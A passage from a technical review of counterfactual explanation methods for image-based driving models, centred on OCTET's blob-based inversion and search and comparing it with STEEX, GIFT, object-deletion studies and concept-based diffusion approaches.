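The first two terms require the reconstruction to match the photograph in its pixels and perceptual features. The third applies the reconstruction requirement to known codes, which keeps the encoder's output within the range that the generator can handle. The last term penalises a reconstruction that changes $f_M$, the decision model's activations at its last convolutional layer, even if a person would hardly notice the difference from the photograph.

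After both stages, the encoder captures the rough structure and colours of a street, but the decision model makes the same decision on the reconstruction as on the original photograph in only 71.5% of cases. Without the decision-feature term in the second stage, the figure is 61.4%.

The optimisation starts from this estimate and adjusts all the blobs for the one photograph at hand. With $\phi$ for the spatial parameters of all blobs and $\psi$ for their style vectors, it looks for

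$$\begin{aligned}(\phi^q,\psi^q)=\arg\min_{\phi,\psi}\;& L_{\text{LPIPS}}\big(G(\phi,\psi),x^q\big)+L_2\big(G(\phi,\psi),x^q\big)\\ &+L_2\big(f_M(x^q),f_M(G(\phi,\psi))\big)+L_2\big((\phi,\psi),E(x^q)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The first three terms were also used to train the encoder. The fourth keeps the blobs near the encoder's estimate. Because the optimisation no longer goes through the layout network, it could otherwise drift to combinations of blobs that match the pixels but make no sense as a street. Epstein and colleagues, however, optimised their blobs for 200 steps without such a term and found that the results remained editable.

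OCTET takes about 28 seconds per counterfactual when it processes 16 at a time. Inversion takes 85% of that time, and the search for the counterfactual takes the remaining 4 seconds or so. A user who has several questions about the same photograph, such as what would change the "Stop" decision and what would change "Turn Left", can reuse the reconstruction and run only a new search for each question.

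### How much of the photograph survives

Zemni and colleagues removed the terms of the inversion objective one at a time and measured the reconstructions. "Decision kept" is the share of images for which the decision model makes the same decision on the reconstruction as on the photograph.

| Inversion objective | FID | LPIPS | Decision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 53.3 | 0.423 | 91.3% |
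| Without the perceptual term | 50.2 | 0.562 | 92.8% |
| Without the pixel term | 57.0 | 0.427 | 91.4% |
| Without the decision-feature term | 54.4 | 0.415 | 73.0% |
| Without the stay-near-the-encoder term | 52.0 | 0.418 | 91.3% |

The decision-feature term matters most for preserving the model's decision. Without it, the optimisation still brings the reconstruction much closer to the photograph than the encoder alone does, lowering LPIPS from 0.546 to 0.415. But the decision stays the same in only 73.0% of images, hardly more than the encoder's 71.5%. A reconstruction can therefore improve a lot on a perceptual measure while capturing little more of what the decision model responds to.

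The last row of the table shows the results without the term that keeps the blobs near the encoder's estimate. FID and LPIPS are slightly better, and the decision stays the same just as often. Zemni and colleagues kept the term because without it some objects disappeared from the reconstructions, especially grey cars that blend into the road. A missing car is a serious error in a driving scene, but it barely changes scores averaged over a thousand pictures.

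On the same 1,000 validation images, STEEX's reconstructions had an FID of 60.2 and an LPIPS of 0.435, compared with 53.3 and 0.423 for OCTET. The LPIPS difference is small, and the FID difference may depend on the evaluation, since Jacob and colleagues had reported an FID of 56.3 for STEEX. STEEX also had the advantage of annotated layouts in this test, and it sometimes reproduced background details such as the shape of trees more accurately. Overall, these results suggest that OCTET reconstructs streets at least as well as STEEX without needing labels, and is better at reproducing lane lines and brake lights, which STEEX sometimes loses.

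### When the decision changes before the search begins

In the remaining 8.7% of images, the decision changes during reconstruction. If the decision is yes-or-no, the search then starts in the target class. The decision loss is low from the beginning and the distance loss penalizes any movement, so the method returns nearly the same reconstruction. That image counts as a success, although it differs from the photograph almost entirely because of reconstruction error. Running the decision model on the reconstruction before the search exposes such cases.

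Reconstruction error also affects images for which the model's decision stays the same after reconstruction. Zemni and colleagues call inversion the main source of non-sparse changes. Their counterfactuals have LPIPS distances of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 from the original photographs, depending on the settings, and the reconstructions alone have a distance of 0.423. With suitable settings, nearly all of the distance is therefore present before the search begins. To isolate the effect of the search, they ran it on generated images, which need no reconstruction, and the changes were much sparser. They considered penalizing changed pixels but rejected this because it would discourage the search from moving objects.

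A later paper that shares two authors with OCTET, *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024), provides some evidence of how this noise affects explanations. *GIFT* used a vision-language model to describe how OCTET's counterfactuals differed from the original driving photographs. The descriptions were "long and noisy". One of them listed new vehicles in the left lane, but also a slightly brighter building and a road "more illuminated by surrounding lights". A language model then condensed many such descriptions into 13 possible causes of the decision "cannot turn right", including a bright dashboard and a wet road. *GIFT* then measured the statistical association between each cause and the decision. Dense traffic close to the car scored 14.0, while the dashboard and the wet road both scored 0.0. Reconstruction error probably explains part of this noise, though the search and the vision-language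 model may have added to it.

In another experiment, on synthetic pictures of coloured blocks and balls, Zablocki and colleagues skipped reconstruction and explained decisions about generated pictures, mainly to save computation. This also removes reconstruction error. The approach works when any typical picture will do, as in a study of a classifier's general behaviour, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why a model failed on a particular photograph.

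Using a driving simulator is another way to avoid the problem. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses CARLA, an open simulator, to render pairs of street images that differ in only one chosen concept, so any difference in a model's response must come from that concept. But a person has to choose the concept in advance, whereas a counterfactual search can find a factor that nobody suspected. Simulated streets also may not look enough like the photographs the model was trained on.

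### The decision model's role in its own reconstruction

The decision-feature term makes the procedure partly circular, because OCTET is meant to reveal what the decision model depends on but uses that model's activations to build the starting image. The 91.3% figure is therefore not independent evidence that the reconstructions retain everything relevant, since the optimisation worked directly on the features from which the model computes its decision.

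The term doesn't favour any particular explanation. It pulls the reconstruction towards the model's features for the original photograph, not towards the target class, so it cannot add a brake light or a lane marking just because the search will later need one. The reconstruction should also affect the decision model as the photograph did. Otherwise, the counterfactual will explain a decision that the model never made, which happens in 27% of images without the term.

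The optimisation might match the decision model's features by restoring a brake light that the pixel and perceptual terms gave little weight to because it covers so few pixels. The concern is that it might instead adjust thousands of style numbers slightly, so that the features match while the brake light remains missing. This would resemble an adversarial example, except that the faint patterns would preserve a decision instead of changing it. A viewer would then see a picture without the brake light and never learn that the decision had depended on it.

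The ablation is compatible with both possibilities. The term raises the share of decisions that survive reconstruction by 18.3 percentage points, while FID improves by only 1.1 and LPIPS gets slightly worse. Neither a restored brake light nor a faint pattern would change FID or LPIPS much. Zemni and colleagues show reconstructions with visible lane lines and brake lights, which supports the first possibility for those images, but we can't tell from them how common this is.

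A second decision model, trained on the same labels but with a different architecture, could help answer this question. If it also kept its decision more often on reconstructions made with the first model's features, that would suggest that the term restores real details of the street, although models can share some invisible patterns. If only the first model did so, the match would probably rest on patterns peculiar to it. The published ablations test only the model whose features were used in the reconstruction.

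This dependence also means that OCTET needs access to the decision model's internal activations, not just its outputs. It reconstructs the same photograph differently for each model, because it fits each reconstruction to that model's features. If two models' counterfactuals differ, part of the difference may come from the reconstructions, so a fair comparison between the models has to start by comparing those.

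## Searching for the smallest change that flips the decision

Once OCTET has recovered the blobs of a photograph, it adjusts them until the decision model's output changes. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{\phi,\psi}\; L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(\phi,\psi)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^q\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^q\rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi_k$ holds the five spatial parameters of blob $k$, $\psi_k$ is its style vector, and the superscript $q$ marks the values recovered from the query image. The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values, so the distance loss is the total absolute change in these values. Zemni and colleagues chose it because they wanted explanations that change few objects. They also wanted to separate changes of position from changes of shape or colour.

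### One step of the search

If the target is "Stop" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the decision loss is $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. The loss falls at a rate of 0.8 as the model's raw score for "Stop" rises. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives through a network, carries this rate back through the decision model to the pixels and then through the decoder to the canvas. This produces a list of numbers $r(u)$ for every canvas location $u$. Each number measures how the loss would respond to a small change in one feature at that location.

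The last stage leads from the canvas to the centre $u_k$ of a blob:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{decision}}}{\partial u_k}=\sum_u \Big[r(u)^{\top}\,T_k(u)\,\big(\psi_k-b_k(u)\big)\Big]\;\cdot\;2\,o_k(u)\big(1-o_k(u)\big)\,P_k\,(u-u_k)$$

$T_k$ is the transparency of everything in front of the blob, $b_k$ is the mixture of features behind it, and $P_k$ is the inverse matrix from the definition of the blob's ellipse. The square bracket gives the change in the loss as the blob becomes more opaque at $u$, for example when car features replace road features. The remaining factors give the change in opacity at $u$ when the centre moves.

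For a round blob with scale 2, the opacity is 0.5 at a distance of 0.2 from the centre, where the formula gives a rate of change of $2 \times 0.25 \times 50 \times 0.2 = 5$. If the centre moves right by 0.01, the opacity rises from 0.50 to about 0.55 at the right edge and falls to about 0.45 at the left edge. The car now covers slightly more road on the right and less on the left. If this makes "Stop" more probable, the gradient for the blob's centre points right.

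The distance loss then pulls each number back towards its original value. With step size $\eta$, plain gradient descent updates a number $z_i$ by

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{decision}}}{\partial z_i}+\lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(z_i-z_i^q)\right).$$

The pull has the same strength $\lambda$ however far the car has moved. After the update, the cycle repeats with a new image.

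The last stage is shorter for the style vector, whose gradient is $\sum_u \alpha_k(u)\,r(u)$, the canvas gradients weighted by the blob's visibility at each location. A distant traffic light covers few locations, and faintly, so its style vector gets a small gradient unless the decision model is very sensitive to those locations. Nearly invisible blobs similarly get small gradients for their scale, because these contain the factor $o_k(1-o_k)$, which is 0.25 at an opacity of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at an opacity of 0.01. Plain gradient descent therefore adjusts a visible car much more readily than it adds a new one.

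### What the L1 distance does

Suppose moving one car by 0.3 would change the decision as much as moving three cars by 0.1 each. The L1 distance is 0.3 in both cases. The squared L2 distance, which STEEX uses, is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for the single car but $3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.03$ for the three, so it favors spreading the change across cars. L1 favors neither spreading the change nor concentrating it, so the decision loss determines which cars move.

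Usually some cars affect the decision more than others, and this is where L1 produces sparse changes. At a minimum of the objective, every number that has moved satisfies

$$\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{decision}}}{\partial z_i}\right|=\lambda,$$

and for every number that has stayed at its original value this rate is at most $\lambda$. The weight therefore acts as a threshold. Take three cars whose movement would lower the decision loss at rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and let $\lambda$ be 0.3 (all invented numbers). Only the first car moves. Under the squared distance all three would move, roughly in the proportions 8 to 2 to 1.

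The threshold also discourages the many tiny shifts that make adversarial examples possible. With a fixed L1 budget $B$, the largest gain in the target score is about $B \max_i |g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the rate at which the score changes with the $i$-th number. Changing one number can achieve this gain, so spreading the budget over more numbers adds nothing. Shifting each of 256 style numbers by 0.002 uses 0.51 of the budget, slightly more than moving a blob halfway across the picture. The result could still be adversarial, since changing one latent number might produce a faint pattern to which the model is unusually sensitive.

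In practice the changes are probably less sparse than in theory. Gradient descent rarely returns a number exactly to its original value. It tends to overshoot back and forth, which leaves many small changes about the size of one step. An extra operation that sets small changes to zero would remove them.

A bigger limitation is that the penalty applies to individual numbers, whereas Zemni and colleagues wanted to limit the number of objects that change. Changing ten style numbers by 0.01 in one car incurs the same penalty as changing one style number by 0.01 in each of ten cars, although a person would count the first as one change and the second as ten. A group lasso penalty, which adds up the unsquared Euclidean lengths of the blobs' changes, would treat each blob as a unit because it can hold all of a blob's numbers at their original values together.

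The penalty also puts different kinds of edit on one scale, although their units have little in common. A blob has 5 spatial numbers, 256 for structure and 256 for style. Sliding a blob across the full width of the image adds 1 to the penalty. Shrinking a blob from scale 2 to scale 0, at which OCTET counts the object as absent, adds 2. If the search applies the formula as written, pushing a car out of view can therefore incur a smaller penalty than deleting it.

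### How the weight can select the explanation

The value of $\lambda$ can determine which of two explanations the user receives. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the target decision is "Stop", and either of two edits to the car ahead would produce it.

| Edit | Decision loss | Distance | Total at $\lambda = 1$ | Total at $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the car closer | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.115 |
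| Brighten its brake lights | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The objective is lower for the move at $\lambda = 1$, lower for the brake lights at $\lambda = 0.1$, and equal for the two at $\lambda = 0.2$. The photograph and the decision model are the same throughout, so a user who sees only the moved car should not conclude that the model is more sensitive to distance than to brake lights. The result depends on $\lambda$ and on how heavily the objective penalizes spatial changes relative to style changes, neither of which is a property of the decision model. Separate weights for position and style would at least make that relative penalty explicit.

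The decision losses in the table correspond to probabilities of about 90% and 95% for "Stop". Both edits are well past the point where the output changes, and the lower $\lambda$ leads to a larger edit that adds only five percentage points of confidence. The search continues past that point because the negative logarithm keeps falling after the probability passes 50%. The objective balances confidence against distance, so its minimum is generally not the smallest change that flips the decision. Stopping as soon as the output changed would give smaller edits, though a viewer might find them harder to see.

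### OCTET and STEEX on four driving decisions

Zemni and colleagues compared OCTET with STEEX on "Move Forward", "Stop", "Turn Left" and "Turn Right". They ran each method with several values of $\lambda$ and plotted the FID of the counterfactuals against their LPIPS distance from the query images, with the success rate beside each point. The plots cover FIDs of roughly 54 to 62 and LPIPS distances of roughly 0.40 to 0.50.

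OCTET also reports results for a style-only version of its method, which keeps all spatial parameters at their original values. This version is a fairer match for STEEX because neither can move an object. With full OCTET, the ability to move objects might explain better results or a worse LPIPS score. The match is still imperfect because STEEX fixes the outline of every object pixel by pixel, whereas a blob fixes only a rough ellipse. Even the style-only search can therefore alter shapes and road markings.

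Both versions of OCTET had lower FIDs than STEEX, and the style-only version also stayed closer to the query images in LPIPS. Zemni and colleagues attribute the LPIPS result to how the methods represent a scene, since OCTET can change one blob while STEEX must repaint all the cars even when only one matters. This explanation is plausible and agrees with their example images, but the methods also differ in their generators and distance losses. They did not run OCTET with a squared L2 distance, so the benefit of L1 rests on the mathematical argument and not on an experiment.

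Much of the FID advantage probably existed before the search began, since the two methods' reconstructions already differ by 6.9 points, nearly as much as the whole range of FIDs in the plots. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which search finds better explanations.

Full OCTET's LPIPS distances vary widely with $\lambda$. At some values it moves objects a lot, and at others its distances are similar to those of the style-only version. LPIPS penalises displacement heavily because it compares the features of two images location by location. A displaced car adds to the distance both where road has replaced the car and where the car has replaced road, whereas brighter brake lights change only one small area.

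Each of the three methods reached a success rate of at least 98.9% on every action with at least one of its settings. Other settings did worse, and one succeeded only 44.1% of the time on "Turn Right". Zemni and colleagues conclude that all three can offer an explanation in almost any situation.

The examples show the difference between full OCTET and the style-only version more clearly than the scores do. For "Move Forward" and "Stop", full OCTET changed the distance to the car in front, while the style-only version changed that car's brake lights. For "Turn Left", the absence of a continuous line on the road seemed crucial. The counterfactuals for the two turns also combined changes to brake lights with changes in how close other cars were. In another "Turn Left" example, the search moved parked cars on the left closer.

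These pictures show that each factor can contribute to a different decision in that scene. When both the brake lights and the proximity change, a user can't tell whether both changes were necessary. Zemni and colleagues show only one photograph per action in this comparison, so a user also can't tell how often each factor matters.

A small experiment with indoor scenes suggests that how much OCTET moves objects depends on the model it is explaining. Zemni and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguishes kitchens, living rooms and dining rooms, using the original BlobGAN for these rooms and generated images as queries. Sofas mattered most visibly, chair style also contributed, and objects moved less than in the driving scenes. This makes sense because a sofa suggests a living room wherever it stands. The contrast is only suggestive, since Zemni and colleagues call these results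 preliminary and the indoor generator differs from the driving one.

### What the scores leave open

A high success rate is only weak evidence that an explanation is good, because the search minimises the decision loss directly. Succeeding nearly always shows only that the optimiser works, although a search that often failed would be of little use. Lowering $\lambda$ can also raise the success rate, so the rate is most useful for checking that two methods succeed about equally often before comparing the size of their changes.

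FID has a different weakness. It measures realism, but *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that plausible counterfactuals can be unfaithful to the model's decision logic. A generator trained on street photographs may darken the sky whenever it brightens a brake light, because the two go together in its training data. The image looks more natural, but the viewer can't tell whether the light or the sky changed the decision.

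None of the three scores counts the objects that changed, although OCTET's distance loss was meant to limit this number. Counting the blobs that moved or changed noticeably would measure it. LPIPS could also be more informative if it compared each counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the query image, since that would exclude the generator's errors.

A stronger test uses models whose decision rule is known. In the *GIFT* experiment with synthetic blocks and balls, Zablocki and colleagues trained each classifier to detect one property, such as whether a cyan object is present. They then derived candidate rules from OCTET's counterfactuals. To test each rule, they added its property to pictures without it, removed it from pictures with it, and measured the average change in the classifier's decisions. This score is 0 if the property has no effect by itself and 100% if it fully controls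 the decision.

*GIFT* recovered the correct rule for classifiers that detect cyan, purple, rubber and metal objects. OCTET's counterfactuals therefore contained enough information to identify these rules, which a success rate could not have shown. But the measured effects were 62%, 71%, 30% and 24%, respectively, even though each property defined its classifier's task. An accurate classifier should respond to almost every perfect edit, so the low scores for rubber and metal probably reflect failed edits rather than wrong explanations.

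### Object-level work since OCTET

In most of the 2026 object-level work on driving models, researchers delete one object, rerun the model and measure how its output changes, instead of searching for a minimal change. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this with 210 street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They detected the objects in each front-camera image and erased them one at a time with an image generator that filled in the background, which produced 3,062 pairs of images. They tested Alpamayo 1, which predicts the car's future path, and scored each object by the average distance between the paths predicted with and without it.

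Traffic lights had more effect than cars or people, despite their small size. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green light. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Deleting objects shows which ones affect the path, but not which of their properties matter. Erasing a red light removes its colour, housing and position together, while STEEX or OCTET could change the colour alone. Deleting a car also doesn't show how much closer it would have to be before the model stopped.

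The rankings were also unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. They infer that the model seldom relies on a single object, but randomness in the predicted paths could produce the same result. Comparing repeated runs on the unedited image would indicate how much of the shift is noise. Panda and colleagues also blanked all cameras except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model may not have behaved as it does on the road.

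Deletion also fails when either of two objects would be enough to cause the decision. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a junction while two other vehicles block its way. Removing either vehicle changes nothing because the other still forces the car to stop, so both appear irrelevant. The paper's remedy is to start from an empty junction and add one vehicle at a time, which shows that each matters. OCTET can in principle find such cases because it adjusts all blobs together and can move both vehicles in the same search. But the gradient may be weak at the start, when moving one vehicle slightly hardly affects the output, and the L1 threshold could then keep both in place.

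Objects are easiest to add and remove when the model doesn't take images as input. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one by one in the CARLA simulator for PlanT 2.0, a planning network that takes a list of objects. This avoids reconstruction error and leaves no background to fill in. The approach can't explain a network that takes camera images, whose decision may depend on a reflection or a lane marking that no object list contains.

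Counterfactual tests on photographs now depend heavily on the quality of the edit. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that write out their reasons before choosing a path. They tested whether those reasons matter by erasing the object the model had named. They first had five people rate three removal methods from 1 to 5 on realism, removal of the object, removal of side effects such as shadows and glare, and preservation of everything else. The best method, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. They also discarded images in which evidence of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's taillights.

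*SparseWAM* (2026) describes similar failures with a general image editor, which sometimes left the target partly visible or altered other road users. Two annotators therefore inspected every edited image and rejected any in which something other than the intended factor had changed, until they had 400 valid pairs for each type of edit. This is a stricter check than FID or LPIPS because it tests whether each image shows the one intended change. It would be harder to apply to OCTET, where nobody specifies the change in advance, though a person could still check for unrelated alterations.

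Choosing the edits is now partly automatic as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), a vision-language model proposes at most one edit per scene from a fixed list of permitted types, so a person doesn't have to choose each one. A diffusion model then alters the photograph, and the driving model runs again with all its other inputs unchanged. The proposed edit depends on the vision-language model's prediction of what might matter, whereas OCTET uses the gradients of the decision model itself.

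## How a user chooses what may change

A user of OCTET can steer an explanation by choosing which latent numbers the search may alter and how heavily it penalises a change to each one. If $S$ is the set of numbers that the user leaves free and $\lambda_i$ is the weight on the $i$-th number, the objective becomes

$$\arg\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(z)),\,y\big)+\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i\,|z_i-z_i^q|,\qquad z_i=z_i^q\ \text{ for } i\notin S.$$

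Numbers outside $S$ keep the values that inversion recovered from the query image. Zemni and colleagues write that users can adjust the weights of different search directions independently, but their formula has a single weight, and they report no experiment that varies the weights separately. All their examples of user control involve choosing $S$.

Using separate weights could change which solution is best. In the invented example of the car ahead, with a weight of 0.1 on everything, brighter brake lights were the better solution, with a total of 0.09 compared with 0.115 for a closer car. If the user doubles the weight on style alone, the total for the brake lights rises to 0.13 and the closer car becomes the better solution. Anyone who shows such a picture to a colleague should therefore also state the weights.

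Freezing a number has the same effect as giving it an infinite weight. The table lists the main choices for OCTET's 40 blobs. It omits the background, which the distance loss doesn't cover.

| What the user leaves free | Numbers | What the search can do |
|---|---|---|
| Style of every blob | 20,480 | Repaint objects and road markings |
| Spatial parameters of every blob | 200 | Move, resize, stretch, rotate, add or remove objects |
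| Both | 20,680 | All of these |
| One selected blob | 517 | All of these, for one object |
| A blob absent from the picture | 517 | Add an object |

The spatial-only search is the natural way to test whether position matters, although Zemni and colleagues' main comparison covers only the style-only search and the search over both. Results from a spatial-only search need careful interpretation because distance from the camera is not one of the five spatial parameters. A nearer car appears both larger and lower in a photograph, so if the search enlarges the blob without lowering it, the picture may show a bigger vehicle at the same distance. The decoder also redraws the car when the blob moves, so the brake lights may look slightly different even though the style vector hasn't changed.

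A search over all blobs tends to change visible objects before it adds new ones. If only absent blobs can change, the search has to make one of them visible or fail. Zemni and colleagues describe OCTET as skipping every blob with a scale of zero or less. If it did only that, the gradient for such a blob would be zero, and gradient descent could never make the object visible. Their searches do add cars, so the blobs they call inactive presumably keep some faint opacity or start the search with a positive scale.

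The photograph also provides little information about what an added car should look like. An invisible blob barely affects the reconstruction, so inversion leaves its style vector close to the encoder's estimate, and the search starts from whatever car that estimate represents.

### Finding the blob that draws a given car

BlobGAN learns its blobs without labels, so the user has to work out which of the 40 produces the car ahead. Zemni and colleagues generated images from 200 sampled latent codes. They removed one blob at a time by setting its size to a negative number, and used a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each class disappeared. They concluded from the averages that blobs 14, 18, 23, 29, 30 and 35 very likely produce cars.

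Next, Zemni and colleagues recorded where the centre of each blob fell in 10,000 generated pictures. Each blob's centres cluster in one part of the picture, so its class and usual location together suggest a label. Blob 30 is probably a car in the middle, and blob 35 a car on the right. They then checked these labels by editing blobs by hand. Resizing blobs 14, 29, 30 and 35 changed the size of cars or made them appear and vanish, and shifting blobs 29 and 30 moved cars.

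They report that the results are consistent across images and make it "fairly straightforward" to find the right blob. That may well be true for prominent cars, but they give no error rate, and their published edits cover only four of the six car blobs. Averaging over 200 pictures also hides variation. A blob that draws a small car in every picture can have the same average pixel count as one that draws a large car in every tenth picture and something else in the rest.

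A bigger concern is that these statistics all come from generated pictures, where the layout network sets the blobs. For a photograph, inversion adjusts the blobs directly, and it may use blob 30 for part of a lorry on the left if that improves the reconstruction. The user can check in a few seconds by removing the blob from the reconstruction and seeing what disappears.

Zemni and colleagues publish pixel counts only for cars and road, so a user who wants to ask about a traffic light has no published blob to start from. The counting method also works poorly for such small objects, because the loss of a light a few pixels wide would be hard to distinguish from the segmentation network's own errors. STEEX is easier to use here because its users select traffic lights by name, though they can't select one car among several.

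### Several searches on one photograph

In one of Zemni and colleagues' photographs, the car ahead seems to have its brake lights on, but the decision model does not output "Stop". They first let the search change only that car's blob. It moved the car closer and increased the contrast of its brake lights, and the output changed to "Stop". A separate search over car blobs absent from the scene added a second vehicle with lit brake lights, and the output again changed to "Stop". Zemni and colleagues call this result unexpected and suggest it could warrant further investigation of the model.

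The two searches leave several combinations untested:

| Car ahead | Second car | Output |
|---|---|---|
| As in the photograph | None | Not "Stop" |
| Closer, with clearer brake lights | None | "Stop" |
| As in the photograph | Present, brake lights on | "Stop" |
| Closer, brake lights unchanged | None | Not reported |
| Same distance, clearer brake lights | None | Not reported |
| As in the photograph | Present, brake lights off | Not reported |

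We can't tell from the first search whether both the shorter distance and the clearer lights were needed to change the model's output. The search continues to raise the model's confidence after the output has changed, so one of the two changes may be unnecessary. To find out, a user can restore the car's original style vector, keep its new position, generate the picture and run the decision model on it. If the output is still "Stop", the clearer lights weren't needed at that distance. The user can also restore the original position and keep the new lights, to test whether the shorter distance was needed. Neither test requires another search.

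When STEEX explained the same DenseNet, red gleams on facades were enough to produce "Stop". Together with the last row of the table, this makes it more plausible that the network responds to red light almost wherever it appears. Adding a second car with its brake lights off would test this. An unchanged output would strengthen the suspicion, but if the output also became "Stop", the presence of another vehicle would be enough to explain the result in the table.

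The choice of blobs also affects the explanation for the "Turn Left" photograph in which the unrestricted search moved parked cars closer. When only a yellow car could change, the search moved it to the left, and when only the road could change, it painted a double line. Each of the three edits changed the model's original output that the car could go left. Zemni and colleagues conclude that the absence of such elements on the left "heavily influenced" the model. The pictures support the weaker claim that each of these obstacles is enough to change the model's output in this scene. They don't show how much each one affects the output relative to the others.

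### What a changed decision implies

A change is sufficient in a given scene if making it alone produces the target output. It is necessary if the model never gives that output for the scene without it. A successful search shows that a change is sufficient but not that it is necessary, because that would require ruling out every other edit. A second search can show that the change is unnecessary by reaching the same output without it. In the "Stop" example, the added car was enough by itself, so the car ahead didn't have to be closer or have clearer lights.

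Changes to different parts of an image often seem to produce the same change in a classifier's output. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets users paint a region on a photograph and changes only the pixels inside it. Giving a cat tiger colouring on either its paws or its snout changed the output from "cat" to "tiger". Editing either the ears and muzzle or the paws and stomach of an arctic fox changed the output to "red fox". In a picture with more than one cucumber, turning one of them into a zucchini was enough to change the output.

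Sobieski and colleagues argue that fixing the region in advance lets the viewer say with certainty what the new prediction is based on. Since all other pixels stay the same, something inside the region must have caused the change. But this doesn't show that the classifier relied on that region in the original photograph, as one of their own experiments illustrates. When they used randomly chosen masks that covered 10% to 30% of the image, the classifier's output still changed in 87.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the animals and the size of the mask. With masks that covered exactly the animal, it changed in 98.9% to 99.4% of cases.

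Sobieski and colleagues use random masks to test their method's versatility, and it passes. However, a search that nearly always succeeds cannot show a user whether a particular region matters. The success rates might be lower for a single blob in a street scene, because the random masks probably often covered part of the animal, and these photographs usually have one dominant subject. Even so, a user who searches one region needs to compare the result with searches of other regions. If a small edit to the car ahead changes the decision while searches limited to a tree or a parked van need much larger edits, the car probably has more influence in that scene.

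OCTET also isolates an object less strictly than a pixel mask does. Its decoder combines neighbouring canvas locations, so changing one blob can slightly alter pixels outside it. To check whether those pixels matter, the user can paste the edited car into the reconstruction and run the decision model on the result. If the output changes back, either the decision depended partly on pixels outside the car or the pasting itself affected the output.

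### When a targeted search fails

The selected object may matter even if the search fails, because changing that object alone may not be enough to change the decision. For example, if a red light and a stopped car are each enough for "Stop", changing only the light won't change the decision.

The search may also fail because of the penalty weight $\lambda$ rather than the decision model, since a high weight can keep every number at its original value. In the comparison of OCTET with STEEX, one method's success rate on "Turn Right" fell by more than half at one value of $\lambda$. Running the failed search again with $\lambda=0$ shows whether the penalty was responsible.

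If that search fails too, the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum or started from a blob too faint to have a useful gradient. Restarting from several positions and scales can reveal this. The generator may also be unable to draw the required change. To test this, the user can make the edit by hand, for example by moving the car's blob, and check whether the picture shows a car in the new place. If it does and the decision still doesn't change, the user has much better reason to believe that the model is insensitive to that edit.

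### Suspected and unsuspected factors

Users can only select objects they think of. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) argue in *SAFE* that the features users select may not be the ones the decision model relies on, which can bias the explanations. Their example is a STEEX user who selects traffic lights when a smaller change to another class would have changed the decision.

The objection is right about distance, because a search over some of the latent numbers can never find a closer counterfactual than a perfect search over all of them. Samadi and colleagues also write that such counterfactuals may lie far from the decision boundary, but this doesn't follow. A restricted search can stop exactly where the output changes, so that its result is on the boundary even if it is further from the query image than necessary.

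Samadi and colleagues describe STEEX and OCTET as methods that work with user-selected features, but by default both search over everything their representation can express. Users can narrow that search, but they cannot remove the limits set by the designers' choice of representation, such as STEEX's fixed layout. Samadi and colleagues' own method also restricts the search, but it uses a saliency map instead of a user's selection, so it inherits any mistakes in the map.

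According to Sobieski and colleagues, the main danger comes from letting the search change any part of the image. In one example, an earlier method changed a classifier's output from "jay" to "bulbul" by altering the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. A viewer who expects the feathers to matter will see that they changed and may not consider the other changes. Having the user choose the region beforehand limits this confirmation bias.

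Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest an order for the searches. An unrestricted search comes first, since it can reveal a factor the user didn't suspect. Targeted searches can then test its changes separately. Finally, the user can freeze every object that seemed important and leave the rest of the scene free. If a small edit to a shopfront then changes the decision, the model depends on the shopfront, even though the earlier searches could change the decision without editing it. Zablocki and colleagues follow a similar order in *GIFT* and report finding unexpected biases this way.

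Recent driving studies with preselected edits skip the unrestricted search, so they can discover only the effects of edits on their lists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* permits edits to traffic lights, pedestrians and stop signs but not vehicles, so its method couldn't have found the effect of the car ahead. *SparseWAM* includes vehicles, but its edit removes a car 5 to 30 metres ahead and never changes the distance.

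Manalu and colleagues use the driving model's written reasoning to decide what to edit. Models can name different objects in the same scene, so the edits can differ between models. This suits their aim of testing the stated reasons, but it would miss an object that influences the path without appearing in the text.

### Named switches instead of blobs

A user wouldn't have to identify blobs if the generator came with labelled controls. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for portraits, C-VCE. Its generator is a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise step by step. The middle of this network contains a list of probabilities for concepts such as "Smiling" or "Young", which it learned from labelled faces. To make a counterfactual, the user sets the relevant entries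 to 0 or 1.

C-VCE encodes the photograph, adds noise to it and removes the noise again over 200 steps. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's switches $c'$ and once with its own estimate of the concepts. The method combines the two predictions as

$$\epsilon^{(w)}=\epsilon(x_t)+(1+w)\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c')-\epsilon(x_t)\big),$$

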